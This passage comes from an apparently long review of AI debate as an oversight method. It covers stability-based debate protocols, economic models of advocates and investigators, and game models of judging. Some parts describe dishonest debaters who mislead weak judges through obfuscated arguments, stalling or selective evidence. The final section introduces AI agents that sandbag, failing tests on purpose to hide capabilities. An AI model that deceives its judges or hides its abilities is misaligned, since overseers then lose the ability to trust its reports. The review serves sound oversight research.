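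Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

### Stability and its cost

An argument is ρ-stable if small chances of error in its subclaims have only a limited effect on its conclusion. More exactly, if the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This bound must hold for every value of ε, however the errors are correlated.

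In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones. Each supportive study would therefore need a 25% chance of being wrong for the conclusion to fail every time, so ρ is 4.

For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. Even if each step has only a 0.001 probability of being wrong, exactly one step could be wrong every time, which would make the conclusion wrong every time.

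The definition also changed in how it handles linked errors of this kind. The earlier version limited errors in conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected version limits errors in marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim on its own. In the 1,000-step case, each step alone is 99.9% likely to be true. But if the first 999 steps are true, the last must be false, so its conditional probability is 0. A limit on conditional probabilities would therefore exclude this pattern of errors, even though a dishonest Bob can use it.

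Suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and Alice is honest. For simplicity, let her split the claim into all 1,000 steps at once, with ρ set to 4. Against an honest Bob, she would earn 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, so he gives each step a 0.999 probability of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other, and Alice can only show that he is off by 0.001 on one step. Her reward drops to 0.001, even though she knows her argument is correct.

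Setting ρ to 1,000 would restore her guarantee but would also shrink the honest reward to one in a million, which would be very hard to detect in training. The paper estimates that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal.

The protocol therefore resolves the judge's dilemma by rejecting arguments that cannot be distinguished from obfuscated ones. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument fragile. An honest Alice has to do the extra work of finding a stable argument, one that survives errors in some of its parts. She needs only one, however many unstable arguments exist. In a code review, for instance, she would need enough tests to make the code's correctness likely even if Bob doubts each test individually.

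This requirement is reasonable when the evidence consists of many studies or witnesses, but it suits mathematical proofs poorly, because one false step can invalidate a whole proof. The paper suggests that future protocols could have a computer check the mathematical parts in a proof language such as Lean and leave only the less exact claims to debate. *Debate update* had already suggested that judges could trust a large argument if it was robust enough to be wrong only when it contained many flaws, and stability defines this idea exactly.

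### A simpler protocol for the same problems

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that works for the same class of stable problems but does not require Bob to estimate any probabilities of truth. They call it FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that turns out to be the same as ρ. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. She loses at once if her answers do not imply her claim.
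2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After d rounds, a person judges the one remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim is true if most of the 99 do. If most do not, at least 17 of her 66 papers do not support it. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object to such a narrow majority instead.

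Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, which he can work out from the structure of Alice's argument. He does not need to know whether any paper is sound.

If Alice's original answer is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another false claim, so she loses a complete run of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times would catch her with 95% probability and take at most 191 human judgements. Checking the full argument, with 99 subclaims per split, would take 970,299 judgements.

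The table compares the two protocols with the recursive debates that OpenAI tried, in which an opponent has to find a flaw.

| | Recursive debate | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Find the false subclaim | Give estimates that Alice cannot reliably improve on | Calculate how sensitive the conclusion is to each subclaim |
| How the debate reaches the next subclaim | Through an objection to a particular claim | Alice picks it | Bob picks it at random, with calculated weights |
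| A false argument whose flaw nobody can locate | Alice usually wins | Alice cannot expect to profit | Alice loses at once if the argument is too sensitive, and otherwise in at least 1 of ρ^d runs on average |
| A true argument that depends on every step | Alice wins if the judge accepts the final claim | Alice may lose most of her reward | Alice loses if its sensitivity exceeds ρ |

FBS debate also offers stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, which limits Alice's reward only on average over many questions, so she could still do well with a false answer to a particular one. In FBS debate, the chance of catching her applies to every question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same rules against any Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable and tractable than training for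 a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The repeated runs depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. In the theorem, the judge never makes a mistake, so an honest Alice wins every run and a single loss proves that her answer is false. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. The judge would then have to compare how often Alice lost with how often an honest debater would lose by mistake. With a catch rate of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, telling those rates apart would take many more runs.

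### What cannot be improved without further assumptions

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better on the same argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final claims are different, reaching the right verdict with 95% probability takes at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58 questions, compared with the 191 runs above. Both numbers grow with ρ^d, which is why they call the protocol instance-optimal, meaning that it is as efficient as possible for each individual argument, up to a modest factor.

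The proof assumes the easiest case for the honest side, in which Bob cooperates fully with the judge and both can see the entire argument. But however they choose m questions, there is some set of final claims that would reverse the conclusion if their answers changed, and they have at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any claim in that set. If they ask about none of them, they cannot tell whether the conclusion is true.

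For an argument that depends on all 1,000 of its steps, this means at least 900 questions for 95% reliability, which is hardly better than checking every step. FBS debate makes explicit how much work such arguments take, but does not reduce it. Whoever sets the limit on ρ has to choose between rejecting more correct arguments and running more debates.

There are two possible ways around this limit. One is to learn about human judgement without asking questions. Complexity theorists have found much stronger protocols for ordinary programs by using their code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person's judgement. The other is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, an ability that FBS debate does not require. Li and colleagues leave open whether this would help.

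Both protocols also require an honest Alice to be able to answer the subclaims she puts forward. This is difficult for the kind of knowledge that worried Barnes and Christiano, where an expert is justifiably confident from long experience but cannot lay out an argument that a layperson could check. Such an expert may have no subclaims that she can answer and a layperson can judge.

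## Economic models of advocates and neutral investigators

The theorems on debate establish how much work a debater would have to do to win, but not whether the reward gives the debater enough reason to do it. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, mostly with courts in mind. In their models, a decision-maker who knows little relies on others to find evidence, and can hire either opposed advocates or one neutral investigator. The models describe people, so applying them to AI debate is an extrapolation.

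### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the best-known argument for hiring people to argue opposing sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates its model before extending it. In the model, a decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be evidence for A and, independently, evidence for B. Searching for either takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. If only the evidence for A turns up, A is the right decision, and likewise for B. If both or neither turn up, the right decision is to keep the status quo.

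The decision-maker can see the evidence but cannot prove to an outsider what anyone found or how hard they looked. A contract can therefore base rewards only on the decision.

Suppose one advocate searches for A and another for B, and each gets a prize if the decision goes her way. The advocate for A wins only if she finds her evidence and her opponent does not, which has probability x(1 − x). She will search if the prize times this probability is at least K, so the smallest prize that works is

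K / (x(1 − x)).

On average she receives exactly K, which covers her effort and no more. The two advocates together cost 2K.

Now suppose one investigator does both searches and gets a prize for either A or B. With one search, he reaches a definite decision with probability x. With two, he needs exactly one of them to succeed, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore improves his chances by 2x(1 − x) − x, or x(1 − 2x), and he will do it only if the prize is at least

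K / (x(1 − 2x)).

The investigator collects the prize with probability 2x(1 − x), so his expected pay is 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x). With K = 1 and x = 0.3, the advocates cost 2.0 and the investigator costs 3.5 for the same effort.

| x | Prize for each advocate | Expected pay, two advocates | Prize for the investigator | Expected pay, one investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.25 |
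| 0.2 | 6.25 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | No prize works | – |

The investigator costs more because finding more evidence can lose him the prize. If he already has evidence for A, finding evidence for B returns the decision to the status quo. As Beniers and colleagues put it, finding two conflicting pieces of evidence is the same to him as finding nothing. An advocate never has this problem because she looks for only one kind of evidence.

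When x is one half or more, a second search is at least as likely to lose the investigator his prize as to win it, so no prize will make him do both searches. Paying him for the status quo as well does not help, since he can get that payment without searching.

This calculation favors the investigator by assuming that he commits to both searches before seeing any results. If he could see the first result before deciding on the second search, he would stop as soon as he found something, whatever the value of x.

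It also assumes that he cannot hide what he finds. If he could, he would still do both searches for a prize of K/(x(1 − x)), the same as an advocate's, and his expected pay at x = 0.3 would fall to about 2.4. But in the 9% of cases where both searches succeeded, he would suppress one result and the decision-maker would mistakenly choose A or B.

### From wages to training rewards

The difference between 2.0 and 3.5 matters little for AI. A wage costs an employer money, whereas a reward in training is a number that the developer can make as large as it likes. Computation does cost money, but the system being trained has no incentive to use less of it unless the developer penalises or limits long searches.

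The cancelling effect would probably carry over, because it does not depend on how much effort a search takes. With x = 0.7, one search produces a definite decision 70% of the time, but two searches produce one only 42% of the time. An AI investigator rewarded for definite decisions would therefore do better with one search even if the second took no effort, and training would teach it to stop looking once it had a case.

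Developers are less clearly limited to such rewards. For questions with known answers, they can reward correct answers directly, and an investigator then loses nothing by finding evidence on both sides. The restriction fits the questions that debate is meant for, which have no known answers to score against. Even for those questions, a developer can read the evidence and reward the system for it, which Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker could not do. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) considers contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision, and finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

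Debate also usually lacks a status quo, since the judge has to pick a winner. If the judge tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced, finding evidence raises a debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100% if the opponent has none and from 0% to 50% if the opponent has some too. The winner's prize therefore has to be 2K/x for both debaters to search. At x = 0.3 that is 6.7 times K, and one debater always receives it. If the prize were money, such a debate would cost nearly twice as much as the neutral investigator.

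### Advocates who search in turn

The coin-toss version has an advantage when advocates can see each other's progress. Beniers and colleagues split the search into two periods. Suppose the advocate for A finds her evidence in the first period and the advocate for B finds nothing. The advocate for B can now achieve the status quo at best. If she gets no reward for the status quo, she stops searching, and the decision-maker never learns whether there was a case for B.

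The decision-maker therefore also has to pay advocates when the status quo is kept. Let y be the chance of finding evidence in the second period after failing in the first. Beniers and colleagues show that each advocate must receive K/y if the status quo is kept and 2K/y for a win. These payments are expensive, partly because advocates can now earn something without doing anything.

For example, suppose each kind of evidence exists half of the time, and one period of searching has a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. The chance of success is 0.3 in the first period but only about 0.17 in the second, because a failed first search makes it less likely that the evidence exists. The payments are then 5.8K for the status quo and 11.7K for a win. Each advocate earns an average of about 4.1K more than the cost of her effort.

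Letting one advocate finish before the other starts is cheaper, because the decision-maker can then set the second advocate's task according to what the first one found. The second earns her prize by restoring the status quo if the first has made a case for A, and by winning for B otherwise. If each side still gets two periods, the profit drops to about 0.75K per advocate, but the process takes four periods instead of two. If each side gets only one period, the advocates make no profit, but they do half as much searching. Beniers and colleagues compare this with government budgets, where a spending ministry makes its case before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

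In the simultaneous version, the payments always add up to 2K/y. The winner receives the full amount, or the two advocates split it evenly if the status quo survives. This amounts to a zero-sum reward in which a draw counts as half a win. So a debate could give both sides a reason to keep looking after one has found something, provided that the losing side earns some reward for narrowing its defeat. Rewarding each debater according to the judge's stated probability would meet this condition. An all-or-nothing verdict would not give both sides a reason to continue if the early evidence were so strong that no reply could change the outcome.

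Searching in turn can also save effort. Beniers and colleagues describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner (1995) in which a firm leans towards expanding its existing production. The sales department first looks for evidence in favour of a new product, and the production department searches only if sales finds some. A developer could call in a second debater only after the first had made a case worth answering, though the judge would need to be able to recognise such a case.

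### Parties who already know the facts

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, nobody has any evidence at the start. In an older argument, from Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the parties already know everything and only have to decide what to reveal. They can hide evidence but not falsify it. Anything that hurts one side helps the other, so one of them will always reveal it. According to Iossa and Palumbo's summary of this result in *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (2002), competition between two perfectly informed parties brings out all the relevant information, even though each conceals whatever damages its case.

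Competition between the parties matters most when the decision-maker is naive and learns only what they tell him. Beniers and colleagues explain that opposed parties make it more likely that he hears the evidence he needs. A sophisticated decision-maker needs competition less because he understands the parties' motives and can treat silence as a sign that someone is hiding something.

That is encouraging for debate, where the judge is weak by design. Debates about a text nearly meet the assumptions if both debaters have read all of it and software checks their quotations. A damaging passage can then stay hidden only if the debater it would help overlooks it. Debates with obfuscated arguments do not meet the assumptions, so competition between the debaters cannot expose the flaw.

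In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) drops the assumption that the parties know everything. He compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who listens to two interested parties. He finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because improving information has increasing returns for an interested party but not for the arbitrator.

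A simplified example illustrates how this can happen. The truth is equally likely to favour Ann or Ben. Ann can prove what happened with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.3, and each speaks up only if it helps their own case. If both are silent, the arbitrator should rule against Ann, since she would probably have had proof if she were in the right. He is then wrong only when Ann is in the right but has no proof, which happens in 5% of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and learns the truth with the average probability of 0.6 has to guess in the other 40% of cases, so he is wrong in 20% of all cases.

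This result depends heavily on the parties having unequal knowledge. If both had proof with probability 0.6, the adversarial procedure would also be wrong in 20% of cases. The result depends just as much on how information is counted. An arbitrator who could carry out both Ann's search and Ben's would never hide anything, so he would learn the truth 93% of the time and be wrong in only 3.5% of cases.

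Irving and colleagues proposed a debate between two copies of the same model, which would be about equally well informed if they had the same access to the evidence. In this example, equal information removes the whole advantage of the adversarial procedure. Shin's argument fits debate better if one side has tools or documents that the other lacks. The judge would also have to know which side that is and treat its silence as evidence against it. Iossa and Palumbo describe this part of Shin's result as placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party.

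### Paying to exaggerate

All the models so far rule out false evidence. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) lets the parties exaggerate at a cost, for example by paying an expert witness more to stretch the truth further. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the correct amount of damages, while the judge knows only how likely each amount is. In the adversarial procedure, the parties decide whether to testify. In the inquisitorial procedure, the judge decides in advance whether to hear both parties, one or neither.

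The analysis starts with a version of the model without exaggeration, in which testimony has a fixed cost and always reveals the truth. The plaintiff testifies if the correct amount exceeds the expected amount by at least the cost of testifying, and the defendant testifies if it falls short by at least that cost. Otherwise, both stay silent and the judge awards the expected amount, so the parties spend money only when that award would be far from correct.

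Suppose the damages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, and testifying also costs $10,000. One of the parties then testifies in about 32% of cases. An inquisitorial judge can't adjust to the case and has to hear testimony either always or never. If society values the average harm from ruling without testimony at $10,000, the adversarial procedure costs about $5,200 per case, including the harm from the remaining mistakes, and the inquisitorial one costs $10,000. The adversarial procedure is cheaper as long as that average harm is between about $4,000 and $34,000. Below this range, never hearing testimony is better, and above it, always hearing testimony is.

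When the parties can exaggerate, whoever testifies does so, and the judge allows for it. If the correct amount is far enough from the expected one, the judge still works it out exactly, and the money spent on exaggeration is wasted. The parties never both testify in the adversarial procedure, but an inquisitorial judge can insist on hearing both. Each then exaggerates less, because the judge gives less weight to what either claims. When exaggeration is expensive and testifying is cheap, this makes the inquisitorial procedure better, however much society cares about accuracy. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, also find that parties distort the evidence less when both testify, and that the judge should hear both if testifying is cheap enough. Vaccari's *Competition in Costly Talk* (2023) also studies costly misreporting by rivals.

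By this definition, an AI debate with a fixed number of turns is closer to the inquisitorial procedure, since the rules require both sides to speak. That part of the result favours debate. The rest depends on exaggeration becoming more burdensome for the debater as it grows, which is doubtful for a language model because writing "certainly" takes no more computation than writing "possibly". The burden has to come from the opponent exposing the exaggeration, or from a scoring rule that punishes overconfidence. Emons and Fluet's judge also knows exactly how much to discount each claim, whereas a weak judge of AI systems would have to learn this from experience.

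### Who has a reason to look

An interested party may be willing to pay for evidence when a neutral judge is not. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) compares experts hired by the parties with experts appointed by the court. The judge wants the right outcome at a reasonable cost, while the parties only want to win.

Suppose that the defendant is in the right with probability 0.6, so without further evidence the judge would rule for the defendant. An expert always reaches a finding, and it favours the right side 80% of the time. If the plaintiff consults an expert, there is a 32% chance of a correct finding in the plaintiff's favour and a 12% chance of a mistaken one. Either would win the case, so the expert raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by 44 percentage points. The expert improves the judge's accuracy by only 20 points, because the mistaken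 findings offset some of the correct ones. If winning is worth as much to the plaintiff as a correct ruling is to the judge, and an expert costs between 0.20 and 0.44 of that value, only the plaintiff will hire one.

Kim also finds a disadvantage. Parties reveal only the findings that help them, so the judge can't tell a party that found nothing from one that is hiding something. If both present findings in their own favour, these cancel out and leave the judge no better informed than before. For the same amount of expert advice, court-appointed experts lead to more accurate rulings.

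AI debaters rewarded for winning would share the plaintiff's motive, so they would probably look for more evidence than a judge would request. They would spend some of this extra effort finding evidence that is genuine but misleading. Debate might therefore help more the less evidence the judge would otherwise look at.

How much each debater searches may also depend on the other. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, finds that advocates exert more effort in the adversarial system, but that this system is not always more accurate. In that model, both parties draw on the same source and would find the same thing, and Kim (2015) notes that, as a result, only one of them searches in equilibrium. Two debaters who read the same document are in a similar position. Reading takes an AI system little effort, so both might still read it, but if a search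 took a lot of effort, one of them might leave it to the other, as in the model.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, reach a related conclusion for experts who can hide what they find. If each expert's payoff is linear in the decision-maker's belief, each investigates less when the other investigates more. Rewarding debaters according to the judge's probability creates this kind of payoff, so the result counts against the graded reward that the sequential model seemed to favour. It probably also applies more directly to AI debaters, because they can normally conceal evidence and advocates in the sequential model cannot.

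*Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who pay for public information about an unknown fact. When one adversary's search costs rise, it collects less evidence and the other collects more. In AI debate, if support for the truth is harder to find than support for a plausible falsehood, the honest debater could do less of the searching.

With a single interested party, the judge also has to decide when to ask for evidence. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) models this problem and shows that if the judge's requests don't depend on earlier results, the party can gather evidence the judge didn't request and report only what suits him. The best policy therefore lets earlier results affect later requests or the final decision, even when those results no longer matter in themselves. In a consultancy, a judge who worked through a fixed list of questions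 would be open to the same tactic, since an AI consultant could run many searches and mention only the ones that went well.

### Spending that cancels out

*Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) revisits a dispute between Richard Posner and Gordon Tullock over whether parties or judges should run the investigation. Posner defended the adversarial system because the people who bear the costs and benefits of a case also control it. Tullock defended the inquisitorial system, objecting that opposing parties duplicate each other's work and produce too much misleading information.

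A standard contest model shows why the parties might overspend. Two parties fight over $100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In equilibrium, each spends $25,000. Neither is more likely to win than if both had spent nothing, but a party that cut back alone would be less likely to win. If the court based half of its decision on evidence it gathered itself, each party would spend only $12,500.

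In Parisi's own model, too, the parties spend less when the court gives more weight to evidence that the judge obtained, or when the judge examines their evidence more closely. The parties' evidence should get more weight when the case matters more to society, and less when litigation is expensive or the court is good at gathering evidence itself. In AI oversight, the judge is bad at gathering evidence, which favours relying on the debaters.

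Overspending could be worse in debate than in court. A litigant eventually runs out of money or decides that the case isn't worth it, but a debater with a zero-sum reward and no penalty for using computation has no reason to stop. The contest model assumes that each side's effort reduces its own payoff. Debate meets this assumption only if the rules impose a penalty, such as the small loss of score for continuing that Barnes and Christiano introduced. Otherwise the developer has to set a limit and guess how much searching is enough.

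Parisi also describes how an active judge can save effort by telling the parties which points seem unclear, so that they don't spend money proving things that no longer matter. A judge who asks questions during an AI debate could do the same, if the judge can tell which points matter.

Even honest evidence can give a distorted picture when each side selects it. Parisi reports a comparison by Froeb and Kobayashi, who treat an adversarial ruling as an estimate based on the most favourable evidence each party found, and an inquisitorial ruling as more like an average of a neutral sample. They find that neither method is always better, because the parties have better information but the inquisitorial sample is neutral. A debate would give the same kind of distorted picture whenever one answer had a few striking pieces of evidence for it and many less striking ones against it.

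The parties may also have unequal resources. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They add that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls what it spends, whereas the parties' wealth limits spending in the adversarial procedure. A developer can avoid this problem more easily than a court by giving both debaters the same budget. Even then, one debater may have a harder task, since refuting a claim can take more computation than making it.

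### When questioning discourages searching

If an opponent can attack evidence as well as present it, the value of finding evidence changes. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) study how the threat of cross-examination affects the hard evidence that two parties with opposed interests gather and submit.

Adapting Dewatripont and Tirole's model shows how the threat could reduce searching. Suppose that genuine evidence survives questioning only 70% of the time. At x = 0.3, an advocate who searches has a 21% chance of finding evidence that the decision-maker believes. She wins if she has such evidence and her opponent does not, so her chance of winning is 0.21 × 0.79, or about 17%, down from 21% when genuine evidence always survived. The old prize of 4.8K is now worth about 0.8K to her on average, which is less than the K she spends on searching, so she stops. The decision-maker would have to raise the prize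 to about 6K to make searching worthwhile again.

All of this depends on the assumption that a skilled questioner can make true evidence look doubtful, rather than only expose false evidence. That could well hold in AI debate, since a dishonest debater is rewarded for misleading a weak judge in this way. The honest debater would then have less reason to look for evidence. A test that gave both sides the evidence in advance would not detect this effect.

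### Watching the judge

Most of these models assume that the decision-maker wants the right outcome. Iossa and Palumbo consider one who may be corrupt or have an agenda. They compare getting evidence from the two parties with getting it from an investigator who has no stake in the case and reports truthfully. To make the comparison fair, the investigator gets two chances to find evidence and each party gets one.

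If the decision is final, the investigator always does better. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the investigator finds and reports the truth in 84% of cases. The parties report it in only 60%, because the party in the wrong hides what it finds.

The comparison can change if the parties can appeal at their own expense. When a neutral investigator reports nothing, there was probably nothing to find, but when the parties report nothing, the side in the right knows that the other side may be hiding something (a 60% chance in the example). Iossa and Palumbo assume that an appeal is more likely to uncover evidence that someone has already found, so the losing side has more reason to appeal when the parties investigate, and a dishonest decision-maker is more likely to be caught. They conclude that the parties should supply the evidence when the decision-maker has a lot of discretion. A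 neutral investigator is better when strict rules bind the decision-maker, because there is less abuse to catch and the parties' concealment does more harm than good.

AI judges have discretion, because an instruction such as "choose the most useful true statement" leaves much to their judgement. They may also have biases that act like an agenda. But the usual debate game does not allow appeals, and the verdict directly determines the reward. To get the benefit that Iossa and Palumbo describe, a developer would need a more reliable judge to rehear some of the cases, and would have to deduct some reward for each appeal so that the loser did not appeal every time. Without that, the neutral investigator does better in their model. The model assumes that the investigator tells the truth, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for an AI system.

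## Game models of AI debate: what the winning rule rewards

Dewatripont and Tirole's model shows how large a prize must be before an advocate will search for evidence. In game models of AI debate, the question is what a debater has to do to win the prize, and whether the debater with the right answer is the one who can do it.

### Debates about single facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simple game called feature debate. In this game, the world is a long list of facts, all of which both debaters know. The question has an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a machine is safe.

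1. Each debater states an answer.
2. They take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed N facts.
3. The judge updates a starting belief on those facts.
4. Each debater loses reward for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final belief, and gains reward for its opponent's distance.

Debaters cannot get away with lying, because the judge can check any single fact, but they can choose which facts to reveal. The judge understands what each fact implies but does not take into account why a debater chose to reveal it.

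If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the judge reaches the right answer whatever the opponent does. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the judge is no longer guaranteed to reach the right answer.

For example, suppose a machine is safe if and only if it passed three tests, and the judge gives each test a 50% chance. The machine did pass all three. The judge starts out 12.5% sure that it is safe, and each pass that Alice reveals doubles this figure. Bob, who argues that it is unsafe, uses his turns to describe the colour of its paint, which doesn't change the judge's estimate. The judge ends up 25% sure that the machine is safe if the debaters get one turn each, 50% sure if they get two, and 100% sure if they get three.

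In the two-turn debate, the best answer for both debaters is 50%. If Alice truthfully answers 100% and Bob answers 50%, Bob wins because his answer matches the judge's final belief. Alice therefore learns to predict what the judge will believe, which is the truth only if she has enough turns to prove it. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side has more to prove than the other.

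On other questions, the judge's belief moves back and forth as evidence comes in. Suppose a court ruling goes through three appeals, each with a 10% chance of reversing the current ruling. All three succeed, so the original ruling ends up reversed. The judge starts out 24% sure of this. Learning of one successful appeal raises the figure to 82%, learning of a second lowers it to 10%, and learning of the third raises it to 100%. If Alice and Bob have one turn each and play as well as they can, the judge ends at 82% when Alice speaks last and at 24% when Bob does.

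Kovařík and Carey suggest using such gaps as a warning sign. If reversing the speaking order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, and its worst-case error is at least half the gap. But a small gap doesn't show that the debate works. In the machine example, the order makes no difference, and the judge is still at 50% after two turns.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Bob might reveal a recall notice for the machine, and Alice then has to use her turns to show that it covers a different model. If each debater has six turns, and a problem takes one turn to raise and three to answer, Bob can use up all of Alice's turns by raising two problems.

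### When each fact counts separately

Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as different people's answers to a questionnaire. Each fact then changes the odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard. Both debaters reveal their strongest facts, and the order of speaking does not matter.

Whether the better-supported answer wins depends on how its support is spread across the facts. Suppose ten facts each double the odds of the right answer, and two facts each multiply the odds of the wrong answer by eight. If the judge starts at even odds, all twelve facts together make the right answer 16 times as likely as the wrong one. The table shows what the judge concludes in shorter debates.

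| Turns per debater | Odds, right to wrong | Judge's belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The right answer is ahead only from the seventh turn onward. If all twelve facts had been equally strong, it would have been ahead from the third. Limiting how much the judge reads therefore favours whichever side has the few strongest facts, and that side can benefit without saying anything false.

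If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can stop as soon as the one who is behind can no longer catch up. In a debate with four turns each, this happens after two turns each. Alice's last fact doubled the odds, so her two remaining facts can at most quadruple them, from 1:16 to 1:4. Stopping early halves the reading, but the judge still reaches the same wrong verdict as after the full debate.

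Kovařík and Carey also prove a limit on the judge's error when some facts matter much more than others. Suppose the first fact can account for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. Suppose also that each turn reveals one binary digit of one fact. After each debater has taken nine turns, the judge's error is at most an eighth of the full range.

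Feature debate doesn't let debaters make broad claims that an opponent can refute, an ability that Kovařík and Carey consider critical. If it did, Alice in the machine example could claim that the machine passed all three tests and leave Bob to name one it failed, which would take her one turn instead of three. The model therefore probably understates what honest debaters can achieve in a short debate, at least when counterexamples to a broad claim can be checked.

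### Choosing the rule that names the winner

The judge in a feature debate takes the facts at face value. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), the judge instead designs a rule and announces it in advance. The true state of the world determines which arguments each debater can make, and each debater only wants to win.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have more often gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 200 historical periods in various countries, 40 include a rise. One side has 32 of these cases in its favour and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side is which. Two economists, one for each side, submit four cases each, and the politician checks all eight. Both economists can always find four valid cases, so the politician can't tell from the number of valid cases which side has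 more in its favour overall.

But one economist can form 35,960 different sets of four from her 32 cases, while her opponent can form only 70 from his 8. The politician can exploit this difference by giving more weight to countries with a feature that has nothing to do with wages, such as a seven-letter name. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to have such countries among them.

A more exact version of this idea works as follows:

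1. For each economist separately, the politician goes through every possible set of four and marks it with a probability of about 0.45%.
2. For every pair of marked sets, one from each economist, the politician tosses a coin to decide which would win.
3. The politician publishes the results, and the economists submit their sets at the same time.
4. A marked set beats an unmarked one. If both are marked, the coin toss for that pair decides, and if neither is, each economist has a 50% chance.

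On average, the economist with more cases has about 162 marked sets to choose from, and her opponent has 0.3. He has a 73% chance of having none. If he has one or two, she almost certainly has a set that beats them. Heckett and Conitzer show that with a rule of this kind, the politician picks the wrong side at most 0.0035% of the time.

This assumes that each economist knows which cases the other can use. If they don't, the politician can put all the sets in a random order and let the higher-ranked submission win. The wrong side, which has fewer cases, then wins with probability 70/(70 + 35,960), or about 0.19%. The rule is this accurate because the economists submit sets of four. If each submitted a single case, the wrong side would win 8 times out of 40, or 20% of the time.

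When debaters can't see each other's options, giving the right side more arguments can make the judge less accurate. Suppose the debater who should lose holds one of rock, paper or scissors, and the debater who should win holds only the move that beats it. The usual rules of the game then always pick the right winner. But if the debater who should win can play any of the three moves, she can no longer work out what her opponent holds, and every possible rule errs at least a sixth of the time. This is a reason to let AI debaters see each other's evidence before they argue.

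Heckett and Conitzer's rules reward having many arguments, so they work only if the right side has more of them. A true answer that rests on one decisive document could lose to a false one with dozens of passable arguments. The rules also take a lot of work, because the politician's list covers about 65 million sets for each economist and the economists have to search it for a winning choice. Even with every possible situation listed, deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method.

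### Debaters that hold back effort

These models assume that both debaters use every argument they have. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study AI agents that may hide what they can do. The designer in their model doesn't know what an agent wants or what it can do. An agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose (sandbagging), but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

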